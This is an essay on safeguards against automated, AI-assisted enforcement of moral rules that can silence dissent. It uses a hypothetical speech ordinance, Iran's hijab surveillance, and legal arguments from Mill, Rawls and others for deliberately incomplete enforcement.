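# Safeguards against using AI to enforce ethical rules in ways that suppress dissent

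## What automated enforcement of an ethical rule is, and what a safeguard must do

Governments have long enforced some rules on moral grounds, such as laws against blasphemy, obscenity and insult. An ethical mandate is a binding rule whose makers justify it as morally required. Automated enforcement is enforcement in which software does some or all of the work of detecting breaches, identifying people, deciding cases and imposing penalties. When an ethical mandate covers speech, assembly or open disobedience, thorough enforcement can silence dissent, meaning any such act that opposes a rule or its makers. Software matters here mainly because it lowers the cost of thorough enforcement. A safeguard is any arrangement that stops enforcement from silencing dissent, such as a legal ban, a court, an appeal or an official's refusal to carry out an order.

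The problem arises across political and religious camps. Iran's government has used cameras to enforce compulsory veiling. Russia's parliament banned "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations" among minors in 2013, in the name of protecting children. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required large platforms to delete manifestly unlawful posts, including hate speech, usually within 24 hours of a complaint. In 2020 governments across the political spectrum banned gatherings, including protests, to slow the spread of Covid-19. These rules and the institutions around them differ greatly in merit. But in each case the rule's makers believe that breaking it wrongs somebody, so the enforcer sees a person who breaks it in protest as just another offender.

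### The enforcement chain

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) defines an automated system as one that takes input from unattended sensors, determines by algorithm that someone has committed a crime or is about to, and then responds. It divides this work into surveillance, analysis and action. A red-light camera system can do all three without a person. A sensor photographs the car, software looks up the number plate, and a printer produces a ticket for the registered owner. For moral rules, it helps to divide these stages further, and to add the translation of the rule into machine terms at the start and the review of the penalty at the end. This gives an enforcement chain of six steps.

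In an invented case, a city council passes an ordinance against "degrading public speech", with a fine of 200 euros. Its sponsors want to protect people from abuse in the street. A woman then stands outside the town hall with a placard calling the councillors parasites.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Where a person used to exercise judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule for a machine | The ordinance and some example phrases | A category, a score and a cut-off | Councillors and courts argued over what "degrading" means |
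| Detecting a breach | Street video, audio, public posts | A list of flagged remarks | An officer heard the remark in context and often let it pass |
| Identifying a person | A face, a voice or an account | A name and address | A witness or officer had to recognise the speaker |
| Deciding | The flag, the name, the cut-off | A finding of breach | A magistrate weighed intent, setting and provocation |
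| Sanctioning | The finding | A fine | An officer could give a warning instead |
| Reviewing | A complaint and the system's record | The fine upheld or cancelled | A judge heard the person and might question the ordinance |

A good deal of the power in automated enforcement lies in writing the rule for the machine. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford University blog Practical Ethics, describes an experiment in which American researchers gave 52 programmers the speed data from one car's hour-long commute and asked each to write software that would issue tickets. Although speed and speed limits are both numbers, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Among other things, the programmers had to decide for themselves whether a continuous stretch of speeding was one offence or many. Escher's *Cod(e)ifying The Law* reports preliminary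 results in which both legal experts and programmers differed considerably in how they encoded a statute. *When logic lays down the law* (2018), which examines the regulation behind tachographs (the devices that record a lorry driver's hours), concludes that when computers enforce an unclear legal text, programmers rather than legislators end up deciding what is lawful.

"Degrading" is a much less precise term than "speeding". To detect it, the city would probably buy a classifier, a program that scores text by how closely it resembles examples that people have labelled. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, lists the labels that five vendors offer. Amazon's service has separate labels for insult, profanity, hate speech, and harassment or abuse. Google's has one for derogatory language, and the scoring tool Perspective has "toxicity" and "identity attack".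 None of the five has "degrading". Someone in the city's purchasing office would therefore have to choose which labels count, and that choice may determine whether the placard is an offence.

The detection step adds its own mistakes. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested widely used open-source classifiers and Perspective on tweets in several languages. Fully automated removal would have either taken down large amounts of non-hateful material or missed a substantial share of the hate speech. The false alarms came mainly from posts that used profane or aggressive language without attacking a protected group, as angry political speech often does. Such posts made up, on average, 38 per cent of the tweets in the top 0.5 per cent by hate score. Newer and larger models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but dissenters need more than accurate detection, as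 the placard case will show.

The main limit on enforcement used to be the difficulty of identifying people. An officer who heard an insult from a crowd rarely learned who had shouted it. In a 2020 report, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights observed that participants in assemblies traditionally had some protection against being singled out, and that facial recognition can identify all or many of them automatically. The European Court of Human Rights quotes the report in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023).

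### Microdirectives, and what a threshold loses

Some legal scholars expect automation to change the form of law. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett start from the trade-off between rules and standards. A precise rule, such as a speed limit, lets people know in advance what to do but fits some cases badly. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, can fit every case, but people can't be sure what it requires until an official applies it. Casey and Niblett predict that lawmakers will set a goal, machines will translate it into simple commands for every situation, and each person will receive the relevant command, called a microdirective, before acting. In *The Death of Law?*, Endicott and Yeung (2021), who oppose any general use of the idea, describe the app that would deliver these commands as a "legal satnav". Under the city's ordinance, the woman's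 phone might buzz as she lifts the placard and display an instruction to cover one word or leave the square.

There is a real case for automated enforcement, because vague moral offences are easy to enforce selectively. An officer can overlook an insult to a neighbour but charge someone for the same insult to the mayor. With a published cut-off that applied to everyone, critics would at least know what they could be charged for. Hartzog and colleagues are wary of automation but accept that more consistent decisions can reduce bias and the abuse of discretion.

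Endicott and Yeung's drink-driving example helps show where the analogy fails. A law against driving while dangerously impaired fits its purpose perfectly, but it makes drivers depend on an officer's opinion. A blood-alcohol limit gives the officer something to measure. It fits less well, because alcohol affects people differently, but this is usually worth accepting to have a measurable standard. Endicott and Yeung would not object in principle to a machine that judged each driver's impairment individually.

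But blood alcohol exists whether or not there is a law about it, and it tracks impairment. A degradation score of 0.8 is a prediction of how the people who labelled the training examples would have labelled this one, with no independent quantity behind it. The score doesn't settle whether "parasites" degrades the councillors or criticises them, which a defendant could once have argued in front of a magistrate.

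Wu (2019) argues in *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?*, using the example of how large platforms police hate speech, that software that merely follows a written rule will produce absurd results in cases that call for judgement, either because they fall at the edge of the rule or because enforcing it conflicts with another principle. Language models now handle context far better than the filters of 2019 did, so the objection that software lacks the skill to judge has weakened. The question of authority remains. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that this question is separate from performance, because even when a system performs very well, the people under it may still ask what right anyone had to set its objectives.

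Microdirectives also put pressure on people who have broken no rule. Penney and Schneier (2023), in *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, imagine a system that tells people what they may say online and keeps a record of anyone who ignores it, for use in a later prosecution. They treat the copyright takedown notice as an early example. A bot finds the material, and the notice tells the recipient to remove it or prove that it doesn't infringe copyright. They report that Penney's empirical work found that personalised legal threats from an authority can have a strong chilling effect, meaning that people give up lawful or harmless conduct because they fear being watched or punished. The woman outside the town hall, for example, might cover the word even if a court would have allowed it.

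### Errors of application and objections to the rule

A penalty can be wrong in two ways. An error of application is a penalty that is wrong by the rule's own terms, for example because the police have the wrong person. An objection to the rule is a claim that the rule is unjust or unlawful, even when officials have applied it correctly.

Vagle, in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, describes a case in which the law was applied to the wrong person. In July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, after a facial recognition program identified her as a match. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges. Lipps did not object to the law against fraud. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time, which an ordinary investigation would have found. Vagle attributes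 such failures partly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

Nikolay Glukhin's case also involved facial recognition, but police identified the right man. In August 2019 Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist then facing prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the ride on the messaging service Telegram, used facial recognition to identify and then locate Glukhin, and arrested him a week later. Russian law allows a solo demonstration without notice unless the demonstrator uses a "quickly (de)assembled object", and a court fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros, for failing to notify the authorities.

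Glukhin raised both kinds of complaint. He argued that his cardboard figure was not a prohibited kind of object, but the trial court replied that the protest had involved a prop. He also argued that, whatever the figure was, punishing a peaceful solo protest violated his freedom of expression. The Moscow City Court called the peacefulness irrelevant because the offence consisted of failing to give notice. That answer is correct under the rule itself. The European Court of Human Rights could look beyond the rule, and held that the use of facial recognition against Glukhin was not "necessary in a democratic society" and that his conviction was also unjustified. A duty to notify concerns public order more than morals, but an enforcer of moral rules could give any protester the same answer as the Moscow court.

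The woman with the placard is in the same position as Glukhin. People who dissent openly often want an audience, and a system that identifies them is usually correct. Better cameras and classifiers would have spared Lipps, but they don't protect the woman with the placard. They may even leave her worse off, because people are less likely to demand reform of a system that rarely makes embarrassing mistakes.

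The boundary between the two complaints can also move. While "degrading" remains a vague word, she can argue that her placard was not degrading, and a court can treat this as a claim that the city misapplied its ordinance. Once "degrading" means a score above 0.8, and her placard scores 0.86, she loses that defence. She has to challenge the cut-off itself, which many review procedures do not allow.

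### Four tests and three settings

A first test of any safeguard is therefore whether it can change the rule itself. An appeals desk that may only check whether the camera matched the right face will correct some injustices but leave the placard fine in place. Abiri calls for an impartial second look with remedies that fix "both outcomes and rules". Fixing the rules is harder, because the reviewer needs power over whoever wrote the ordinance or set the cut-off.

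Independence from the enforcer matters for much the same reason. The office that issues the fines has a budget and a reputation to protect. It may still handle a facial misidentification honestly, since it also wants to fine the right person, but it has far less reason to listen to someone who says the ordinance should not exist.

A safeguard also needs to act before the harm is done. Glukhin was arrested a week after the protest, and the judgment in Strasbourg came nearly four years later. Refunding a fine does not bring back a demonstration that never took place, and people who stayed at home out of fear seldom bring a case. The UN High Commissioner's report suggested that states consider having an independent body, preferably a judicial one, authorise facial recognition at assemblies, which would put the check before any scanning of the crowd.

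Finally, a safeguard must cope with the number of decisions a machine can make. Wu points out that software might make billions of decisions in the time a human court needs for one. Far fewer are enough to cause trouble. If the city issues 4,000 fines a week and one recipient in ten appeals, twenty-minute hearings will take 133 hours a week, more than three full-time adjudicators can cover. Adding cameras increases the number of fines at little cost but doesn't make hearings any cheaper.

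Platforms already face this shortage. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* simulated a system in which people review what a classifier flags. With the numbers of moderators that platforms report, the system prevented only 24.5 per cent of exposure to hate speech, on average across six languages. A shortage of reviewers leaves flagged speech up on a platform that waits for a human decision before removing anything, whereas it leaves wrongful fines in place in a city that fines first and reviews later.

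Few safeguards do well on every test. A constitutional court may be able to strike down the ordinance, but it works slowly. An official monitoring the system can stop a fine before it goes out, but works for the enforcer.

How well a safeguard works also depends on who is misusing the system. A careless authority is the easiest to correct because it does not want to make mistakes. For example, the police department in West Fargo, North Dakota, changed its policies on AI after the Lipps arrest. Officials who overstep the law are harder to stop because they do it deliberately and may hide it, but independent courts and regulators can still act once they find out. If the government misusing the system controls those courts and regulators, a safeguard may remain in the rules with nobody willing to apply it.

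A single case can have features of both settings. Glukhin complained on appeal that the police had used search powers that Russian law reserves for criminal offences. Russia's own Constitutional Court had held in 1998 that such searches must stop once it becomes clear that the offence is not a crime. On this account, officials exceeded their powers and a legal remedy was available. But the Moscow City Court held that the police had collected their evidence lawfully under a different statute, the Police Act. By the time the Strasbourg judges ruled, the Russian government had not communicated with them for more than a year.

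## How Iran automated enforcement of its dress code, and why enforcement receded

Iran has required women to cover their hair and wear loose clothing in public since soon after the 1979 revolution. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old Kurdish woman, died after the morality police detained her for allegedly wearing her headscarf improperly. Her death set off months of protests, and security forces killed more than 500 people while suppressing them. Many women have gone bareheaded ever since. Sedigheh Vasmaghi, an Iranian lawyer and scholar of Islamic law, calls this a form of civil disobedience in *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures*, an Associated Press report published in The Korea Times in September 2026. Some women no doubt just prefer to go without a scarf, but many do it to challenge the state, and hardliners treat it as a challenge, so enforcing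 the dress code also suppresses dissent.

Street patrols became risky for the government after 2022 because any arrest might start more protests. So the police turned to methods that let them warn and punish women without stopping them.

### From a number plate to a warning

According to FilterWatch (2024), a group that studies digital surveillance in Iran, the Naji Research and Development Company built a phone app called Nazer (Persian for "overseer") so that police officers and selected citizens could report unveiled women. In autumn 2024, for example, a user who saw a woman driving through Tehran with her hair uncovered could have reported her through the app.

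In *Nazer App*, Mohajerin and Rashidi (2024) analysed a copy of the software. Anyone could download the file, but the police had to approve each user and device before it would work. The user enters the car's number plate, its model, the time and the place. He can photograph the plate, but the app has no function for photographing faces and no facial recognition. The manual doesn't define proper hijab, so the user decides whether a woman has broken the rule.

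According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Islamic Republic* (2025), his entry flags the car online, alerts the police, and immediately triggers a text message to the car's registered owner. The message warns that she has violated the hijab laws and that the police will impound the car if she ignores the warning. Apparently nobody has to check the man's report before the message goes out. In the enforcement chain, a volunteer does the detecting, a vehicle registry supplies the name, and the step of deciding has almost disappeared. Mohajerin and Rashidi object that no independent judge oversees any of it.

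The method inherently risks blaming the wrong person, because a number plate identifies the car's owner and not the woman in the passenger seat. When the police first tried the system in May 2019, they summoned recipients of the texts to a police station. Many said the messages were wrong, and some families quarrelled over them. A judiciary spokesman acknowledged the problems, but the police kept the project and expanded it after the 2022 protests.

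Officers at the roadside still have to carry out the threat, and this can end in violence. In July 2024 police shot and paralysed a woman who was fleeing a checkpoint near the Caspian Sea. Activists say she had received one of the warning texts, according to National Herald's *Iran using surveillance to target women violating headscarf law*.

The app could also be extended beyond the dress code. When a user asked whether he could report dog walkers and noise, the support team answered that Nazer took only hijab violations. But Mohajerin and Rashidi found a dormant menu in the code that listed public disturbances (the security services' usual term for protests), drinking alcohol, eating in public during Ramadan and cruising the streets in a car. In September 2024 an update extended reporting to women in taxis, ambulances and public transport. Once the police have linked reports to a registry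 and the registry to text messages, they can add another offence with little more than a new menu entry.

### Drones, faces and databases

The UN investigators collected more than 38,000 items of evidence and interviewed 287 victims, witnesses and others, although Iran never let them into the country. They concluded that the state had used drones to monitor hijab compliance in Tehran and in the south in April 2024. They reported with less certainty that facial recognition software had been installed that month at the entrance to Tehran's Amirkabir University of Technology. The police also launched the Noor ("light") plan that month, sending officers across the country to confront unveiled women. A human rights organisation counted at least 618 arrests under the plan in 2024.

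Surveillance also supplied evidence for trials. According to the UN Human Rights Council's investigators, courts convicted women based on "pictures submitted by the police". Most received a fine, and at least one woman's bank account was closed. Roshnak Alishah received 14 lashes after posting a video of herself, unveiled, confronting a man who had assaulted her.

Iran seems to have relied mostly on older technology, rather than drones and face scanners, to identify women. *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of “Surveillance and Interception” on Citizens* (2025), a study by the research organisation Holistic Resilience, found little sign of a working national facial recognition network, only pilot projects in places such as metro stations and shopping centres. In the 2025 hijab campaign in Mashhad, Tehran, Shiraz and Isfahan, the authorities identified women through number plates, vehicle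 ownership records, mobile phone data and the civil registry. Biometric Update covered the study in a 2026 article, *Iran marries surveillance infrastructure, national ID to control population*, which credits it to the analysis group Raaznet.

Phone data makes it possible to identify a woman on foot. An IMSI-catcher imitates a mobile phone mast and collects identifying numbers from nearby phones. These numbers can be matched to names through Shahkar, a database that links every SIM card to a national identity number. Another database, Hamta, tracks handsets. According to Holistic Resilience, people start the process, digital systems record and match the data, and warnings go out automatically.

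The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the UN investigators reported facial recognition at only one gate. Other evidence of facial recognition is thin. Raaznet lists trial gates in Tehran's metro that were meant to turn away unveiled women. Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, reports that an Iranian journalist posted a photograph in December 2023 of a control screen in the Mashhad metro, which reportedly showed passengers' pictures with their age and gender. But software can estimate a person's age without identifying them. FilterWatch (2023) reasonably questioned why the state would need a bill making private companies report unveiled women if its cameras worked as well as officials claimed. Officials had a motive to exaggerate, because a woman who believes that every camera can recognise her may cover her hair even if none can.

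A safeguard that only banned facial recognition would have left most of Iran's enforcement chain in place. States keep vehicle and identity registers for ordinary purposes such as road safety and tax, and many require people to register their SIM cards.

### The halted law and the retreat from the streets

Parliament's "hijab and chastity" law would have given these methods a firm legal basis. Article 29 required the police to identify improperly veiled people with fixed and mobile cameras, artificial intelligence, citizens' reports and identity systems. Article 64 obliged public bodies, banks and private companies to share their camera footage and give the police access to people's identity data. Penalties included up to ten years in prison and fines of up to the equivalent of 12,000 dollars. The law was due to take effect on 13 December 2024. A day later the Supreme National Security Council,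 the state's highest security body, announced that it had suspended the law for further review.

In March 2026 the law was still waiting for the president's signature, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Enforcement continued under older laws that still required the veil. Officials reported more than 97,500 warnings over the New Year holiday in spring 2025, and women in Tehran, Gilan and Isfahan provinces kept receiving texts. In October 2025 the head of Tehran's headquarters for promoting virtue announced a force of 80,000 trained volunteers to monitor women's dress.

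Enforcement receded most clearly in 2026, after two shocks. In January security forces killed thousands of people while crushing nationwide protests that had begun over the economy. On 28 February Israel and the United States began a bombing campaign that killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?*, by Kaviani and Farangis Najibullah, reports that by the end of June patrols had largely vanished from the streets and uncovered hair was commonplace. Three women told the Associated Press that no one had commented when they passed through security checkpoints bareheaded. Members of the Basij, the volunteer militia that enforces morality rules and helps crush protests, often staff those checkpoints.

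Officials have openly explained their restraint. The Korea Times quoted Gholam Ali Haddad Adel, a politician and the father-in-law of the new Supreme Leader, as saying, "We can't enter into that front as we ought to because of wartime conditions." The head of the Basij told his commanders to handle the headscarf issue without harming "internal cohesion".

### Cafes, shops and the "moral security" office

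While street enforcement weakened, the authorities put pressure on businesses. They closed at least 50 cafes, restaurants, wedding halls and clothes shops between late June and early October 2025, according to *Iran's New Tactics to Crush Mandatory Hijab Resistance* (Center for Human Rights in Iran, 2025). Eleven of the closures were in Borujerd and at least ten in Kashan, but only five were in Tehran, a far larger city. A cafe owner in Andimeshk, a small city in the south-west, said officials had threatened him with serious consequences if they saw another unveiled woman on the premises.

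Closing businesses is an efficient way to enforce the dress code when many women disobey it. The police can find a cafe owner without cameras or databases, and he has a licence to keep and rent to pay. He also has to enforce the code on his customers, without pay. The closures continued in 2026. *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (Karimi and Lister) cites a human rights group's count of at least seven cafes and restaurants closed in Tehran on 19 July, and reports ten more closures in South Khorasan province.

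In August Tehran's prosecutor, Ali Salehi, announced a special prosecutor's office for "moral security", reportedly with 12 judges. The headline of the Jerusalem Post's report, *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court*, calls the office a court. Its first targets were shops selling "unconventional clothing" and material on the internet, which a monitoring unit reviews continuously. It is unclear whether people or software review the material. Salehi said that the authorities had already arrested a man and a woman over a video about Arbaeen, a Shia mourning ceremony, and blocked their page.

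Dadbaan, an Iranian network of lawyers, objected that the state may not detain people for their clothes or posts unless a law explicitly makes the conduct a crime, and that "moral security" is too vague to be an offence. The legal argument is strong, but it can succeed only if a court is willing to act on it, and the judiciary's leaders are directing this campaign.

The situation has changed almost every month since then. On 18 September many women ran bareheaded in a marathon in Tehran, and prosecutors opened a case against the organisers. Around the end of the month the head of the judiciary, Gholamhossein Mohseni Ejei, ordered firm action against "social anomalies" but also told prosecutors to proceed "with prudence", according to the Romanian report *Femeile fără hijab, catalogate drept „anomalii sociale” în Iran*. In October Tehran's judicial chief met the prosecutor and the city's police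 commander and warned that the authorities would not tolerate "nudity", according to Infobae's *La Justicia de Teherán restringe más las libertades* (2026).

Later that month Salehi asked the intelligence services and the Revolutionary Guards to find "organised gangs" behind the trend. He also said that 28 state agencies had legal duties in the matter and asked inspectors to review their performance within a month, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *إيرانيات يتحدين القيود ويخترن ملابسهن بحرية*. In November police arrested an unstated number of people on Iranshahr Street, a strip of cafes popular with young people. Prosecutors linked those arrested to groups that promote unveiling, ABC Color's *Las autoridades iraníes detienen a varias mujeres por no usar el velo* (2026) reports. Women in Tehran were still going out bareheaded in mid-November.

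### Whether mass non-compliance is a safeguard

Mass disobedience could be seen as a safeguard in its own right, since it achieved for Iranian women what no court or regulator in the country had. Large numbers overwhelm the people who have to stop, charge and try offenders. They also make enforcement politically riskier, because punishing a common practice angers many households at once. Unlike a court or an appeals desk, which struggles as cases grow, mass disobedience gets stronger with numbers, because each woman who joins in makes it a little safer for the next. In Exame's *A revolução silenciosa nas ruas de Teerã* (2026), a 57-year-old jeweller says that she goes without a scarf because she sees other women doing so, though she puts one on near official buildings.

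The war cannot fully explain why enforcement receded. The Security Council halted the new law in December 2024, six months before the June 2025 war with Israel and more than a year before the larger war of 2026. Fear of unrest probably mattered a good deal, but it had not stopped the police from launching the Noor plan in April 2024, when the protests over Amini's death were still recent. That summer, Masoud Pezeshkian was elected president after promising to ease enforcement, and conservatives still blame him for blocking a stricter policy. Disobedience seems to have worked partly because it gave one faction in a divided government a reason to hold back.

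The war has since given leaders a reason to avoid a second conflict at home, as Haddad Adel argues. That reason will disappear when the fighting ends, and Vasmaghi fears a new crackdown then. The war also gives hardliners an argument for acting now. The newspaper Kayhan, which the Supreme Leader's office oversees, has called unveiling a security threat. The government killed thousands of protesters in January and can still use force, but for now it has chosen to use little of it over headscarves.

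Iran still punishes individuals. In June 2026 a court in Qom sentenced the singer Parastoo Ahmadi and eight colleagues to 74 lashes each, after she had livestreamed a performance with her hair and shoulders uncovered. Another singer, Hiwa Seyfizade, said in August that she had been sentenced to four years in prison after a public concert. In *Women’s rights should be on the agenda in Iran talks*, Al-Aqidi argues that people easily mistake a shelved law for a change in rights. She cites the monitoring group Hengaw, which reported 5,000 arrests of women in the first half of 2026 but had fully verified only 368 identities by July. Not all of those arrests were about dress, so they don't measure hijab enforcement, but they show that going bareheaded among many others does little to protect a woman the state wants to arrest for another reason.

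Disobeying a rule is safer when many others are doing the same. Many women can go without a scarf at once, because each can do it every day without any organisation. A singer, a defence lawyer or the woman with her placard outside the town hall stands out, and the police can punish any of them without provoking everyone else. Those who disobey first also suffer the most, because few others have joined them yet.

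Cheaper automation would remove some of the constraints on the Iranian authorities. Holistic Resilience observed that smart cameras could recognise faces but could not judge whether a woman's dress broke the law, which is one reason the system needed volunteers. Current image models can tell whether a person's hair is covered, so this limitation is shrinking. Cameras that report every woman with uncovered hair would make the 80,000 volunteers largely unnecessary, along with any officers reluctant to enforce the rule.

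Automation would not remove public anger as easily. In 2019 the texts caused an outcry even though no officer had confronted anyone, and a system that fined every unveiled woman in Tehran would affect far more families. A cautious government would therefore probably not aim for perfect enforcement. It could record everyone and penalise a few, or start with small fines and raise them slowly.

Penalties that need no police officer are the greater danger to this safeguard. According to Holistic Resilience, a former chairman of parliament's judiciary committee wanted the state to identify women by facial recognition and then suspend their civil rights. Fakti.bg's *How the Tehran regime plans to force women to cover their heads* reports that some women already say clinics and banks have turned them away for being unveiled. If software could freeze a bank account or cancel a permit automatically,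 enforcement would involve no checkpoints or shootings, and people would have much less to film and protest about.

Iran has not done this on a large scale, but it still makes access to things people need conditional on following the dress code. On 6 December 2026 the police chief opened motorbike licences to women for the first time, on condition that they wear the hijab, according to AFP's *Iran says women can have motorbike licences, must wear hijabs* (2026). Many women already ride without a licence or a headscarf. Those who get a licence will have legal protection after an accident, but they could lose the licence if they don't wear the hijab.

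## Leaving room to break the rule

Mass disobedience won Iranian women some freedom because the authorities could not punish everyone, or did not dare to. Several legal scholars argue that governments should deliberately leave gaps like this and stop short of perfect enforcement, in which the authorities prevent or punish every breach of a rule.

Thomas (2024) argues that the state ought to enforce its laws but also has a duty not to enforce them as fully as it can, unless there are strong reasons to do so. Thomas argues that maximal enforcement would waste money, oppress people, weaken their moral reasons for obeying, slow moral progress, entrench inequality and treat every citizen as a likely criminal. Of these objections, the one about moral progress matters most for dissent, while the one about waste weakens as software makes enforcement cheaper.

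### Preventing a breach and punishing it

*Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (Rich, 2013) uses the term "impossibility structure" for a government measure that makes a crime effectively impossible. Ordinary criminal law, by contrast, prohibits an act but leaves people able to commit it. In the 1970s American regulators briefly required new cars to have a device that kept the engine from starting until the driver fastened the seat belt. The public objected so strongly that Congress banned the requirement.

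Suppose the city with the ordinance against degrading speech made every print shop install software that refuses any text scoring above 0.8. The woman could not get her placard printed, and without it nobody in the square would see a protest. She would have broken no rule, so the city would have nobody to charge and no court would hear the case. She could still write a sign by hand, but a similar filter on her phone would be harder to get around.

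According to a 2010 post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, if breaking the law were impossible, Rosa Parks would never have reached the front of the bus, and the tax Henry David Thoreau refused to pay would have been taken out of his wages. Rich adds that people may not notice that an option is gone, or may not know that the government removed it. Onlookers also learn little from a failed attempt. Once people know that software will block anything illegal, they can try things without worrying, so onlookers can't tell a protester from someone testing the filter.

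Punishing an act afterwards leaves people more opportunity to contest the rule than preventing the act does. If a woman is fined after protesting in a square, people have already read her placard. She can appeal, and a newspaper can report the case. Glukhin could take Russia to the European Court of Human Rights because he had made his journey with a cardboard figure and a Moscow court had fined him for it.

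But Stanford CIS also asks whether a government that could make murder impossible would decline to do so. Few people would want it to decline. Potential victims have a strong claim to protection, and reformers don't need people to commit murder to show that the law against it is wrong. Thomas grants, for the sake of argument, that the state should enforce the law against premeditated murder as fully as possible, but denies that the same follows for every serious crime. His examples include Operation LASER, a Los Angeles police programme that contacted some of its targets, directly or through friends and family, more than thirty times a week. Thomas doubts that such intrusion would be acceptable even if the police used it only against serious crime.

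The argument for gaps can therefore apply only to some rules, and it is hard to say which. The councillors may sincerely feel degraded, and they would claim the same protection as other victims. One compromise would ban continuous scanning for an offence but let the injured person complain to a court. Most victims would keep a remedy, and the city would lose its automatic list of critics. This would not work for young children or people too frightened to complain, so investigators would still have to look for abuse without waiting for a complaint.

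### Why wrong rules need people who break them

The case for leaving gaps in enforcement rests on three claims. Moral rules can be wrong. Societies correct some wrong rules only after people openly break them. Perfect enforcement stops people from breaking them, so the wrong rules last longer.

The classic defence of the first claim is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes that he cannot be mistaken. He agreed that governments have to act on their best judgement even though it may be wrong, but said that we have good reason to trust a belief only if others have been free to refute it and have failed. By this reasoning, the city may enforce its ordinance, but not so thoroughly that nobody can show it to be a bad one. Mill was defending speech here, and he accepted that the state may stop conduct that harms others, so his argument applies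 better to the placard than to lawbreaking in general.

Rich's evidence for the second claim comes from American courts. The Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage in 1967, after Virginia convicted Mildred and Richard Loving under it. The Court struck down Texas's ban on flag burning in 1989, after Texas convicted Gregory Lee Johnson, and the state's ban on gay sex in 2003, after Texas convicted John Lawrence and Tyron Garner.

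Legislatures can repeal bad rules without anyone breaking them, but Custers (2023) points out in *The right to break the law?* that the people who suffer most under a rule may have no fair way to change it. Under apartheid in South Africa, both the laws and the procedures for changing them were unjust. Custers argues that excluded groups often need some disobedience to get their complaints onto the agenda. A rule against protest creates a similar problem even in a democracy, because campaigning against the rule may itself break it.

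The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of when such disobedience is justified. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he describes civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change a law or policy. Those who commit it appeal to the majority's sense of justice and accept the legal consequences to show their general respect for law. Rawls thought it justified mainly against clear and serious injustice, after ordinary political appeals had failed. He had in mind a society that is nearly just, and he thought civil disobedience could help keep it that way.

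Custers compares the process to evolution. A species with more genetic variation has a better chance of surviving when its environment changes. In law, disobedience and uneven enforcement supply the variation, while legislators, judges and enforcement officers decide which departures from the rules to keep. Many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed them. Custers accepts that most departures, like most mutations, do no good, and that evolution does not always bring improvement.

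The analogy explains why a legal system without variation would adapt badly, but it gives less reason to expect one with variation to adapt justly, because the people who choose which laws to keep often wrote them or benefit from them. A legislature that wants to silence its critics, for example, may keep the laws that do so most effectively.

### What full detection would take away

If civil disobedients accept punishment, a system that catches all of them might not seem to harm their cause, because a protester who wants to be arrested doesn't need to avoid cameras. This is a good objection to the claim that surveillance alone makes civil disobedience impossible.

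But a penalty can arrive too early or in the wrong form. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals with little supervision, to remove the staff shortages that have always limited enforcement. They could then find and penalise even trivial offences. Kolt warns that people who want to challenge a law might face sanctions before they can make their case in court. An automated fine also arrives by post, out of sight of the public that Rawls's protester is addressing. And if the city counts each camera's sighting as a separate offence, ten cameras around the square will turn a 200-euro fine into 2,000 euros within minutes.

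Full detection does the most damage to people who break a rule quietly. Thomas argues that weak enforcement of marijuana laws let people judge the drug's effects for themselves, and that weak enforcement of sodomy laws made it easier for gay couples to live together, which helped change their neighbours' minds. He presents these as plausible histories, not measured effects. Of the people in Rich's three cases, only Johnson was protesting. The Lovings were living as a married couple, and the police arrested Lawrence and Garner at home. Quiet breaches can also lead to reform, so the second claim is too narrow.

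These cases also show that a rule can be hard to challenge if it is never enforced. Each defendant reached the Supreme Court because the state had prosecuted them. A law that the police never apply produces no defendants, although people may still fear it. The history therefore supports enforcing rules incompletely rather than not at all.

A defender of full detection could argue that voters would quickly repeal a bad law if all of them suffered under it. *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* tests a similar idea with an imaginary technology called "the Watcher", which immediately and unerringly reports who committed virtually any crime, and doubts that it would improve the law. Quick repeal is most realistic for rules that nearly everyone breaks. Custers cites 7.8 million traffic offences in the Netherlands in 2020, and a parliament whose members were fined every week might well raise the speed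 limit. But the councillors will never call themselves parasites outside the town hall, so even strict enforcement of the ordinance would not affect them.

### Whom the gaps protect

A serious drawback of patchy enforcement is that it lets officials choose their targets. Thomas calls underenforcement a "double-edged sword". After a police officer shot and killed the teenager Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, the US Department of Justice found that the city's police had enforced rules against jaywalking far more heavily against Black residents. Many sodomy laws applied to everyone on paper, but people understood that they were aimed at gay people. A government can use an old, widely ignored rule against its critics in the same way.

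Thomas replies that maximal enforcement would also be unequal. It would fall hardest on the people who are easiest to catch, while senior executives could use the structure of their companies to avoid blame and rich defendants could delay their trials. That is probably true, but it doesn't make selective enforcement fair. It would be better to stop officials from choosing which violations go unpunished. If the city may pursue only one flagged remark in ten, an outside body could pick the cases at random, so that insulting the mayor would be no riskier than insulting a neighbour.

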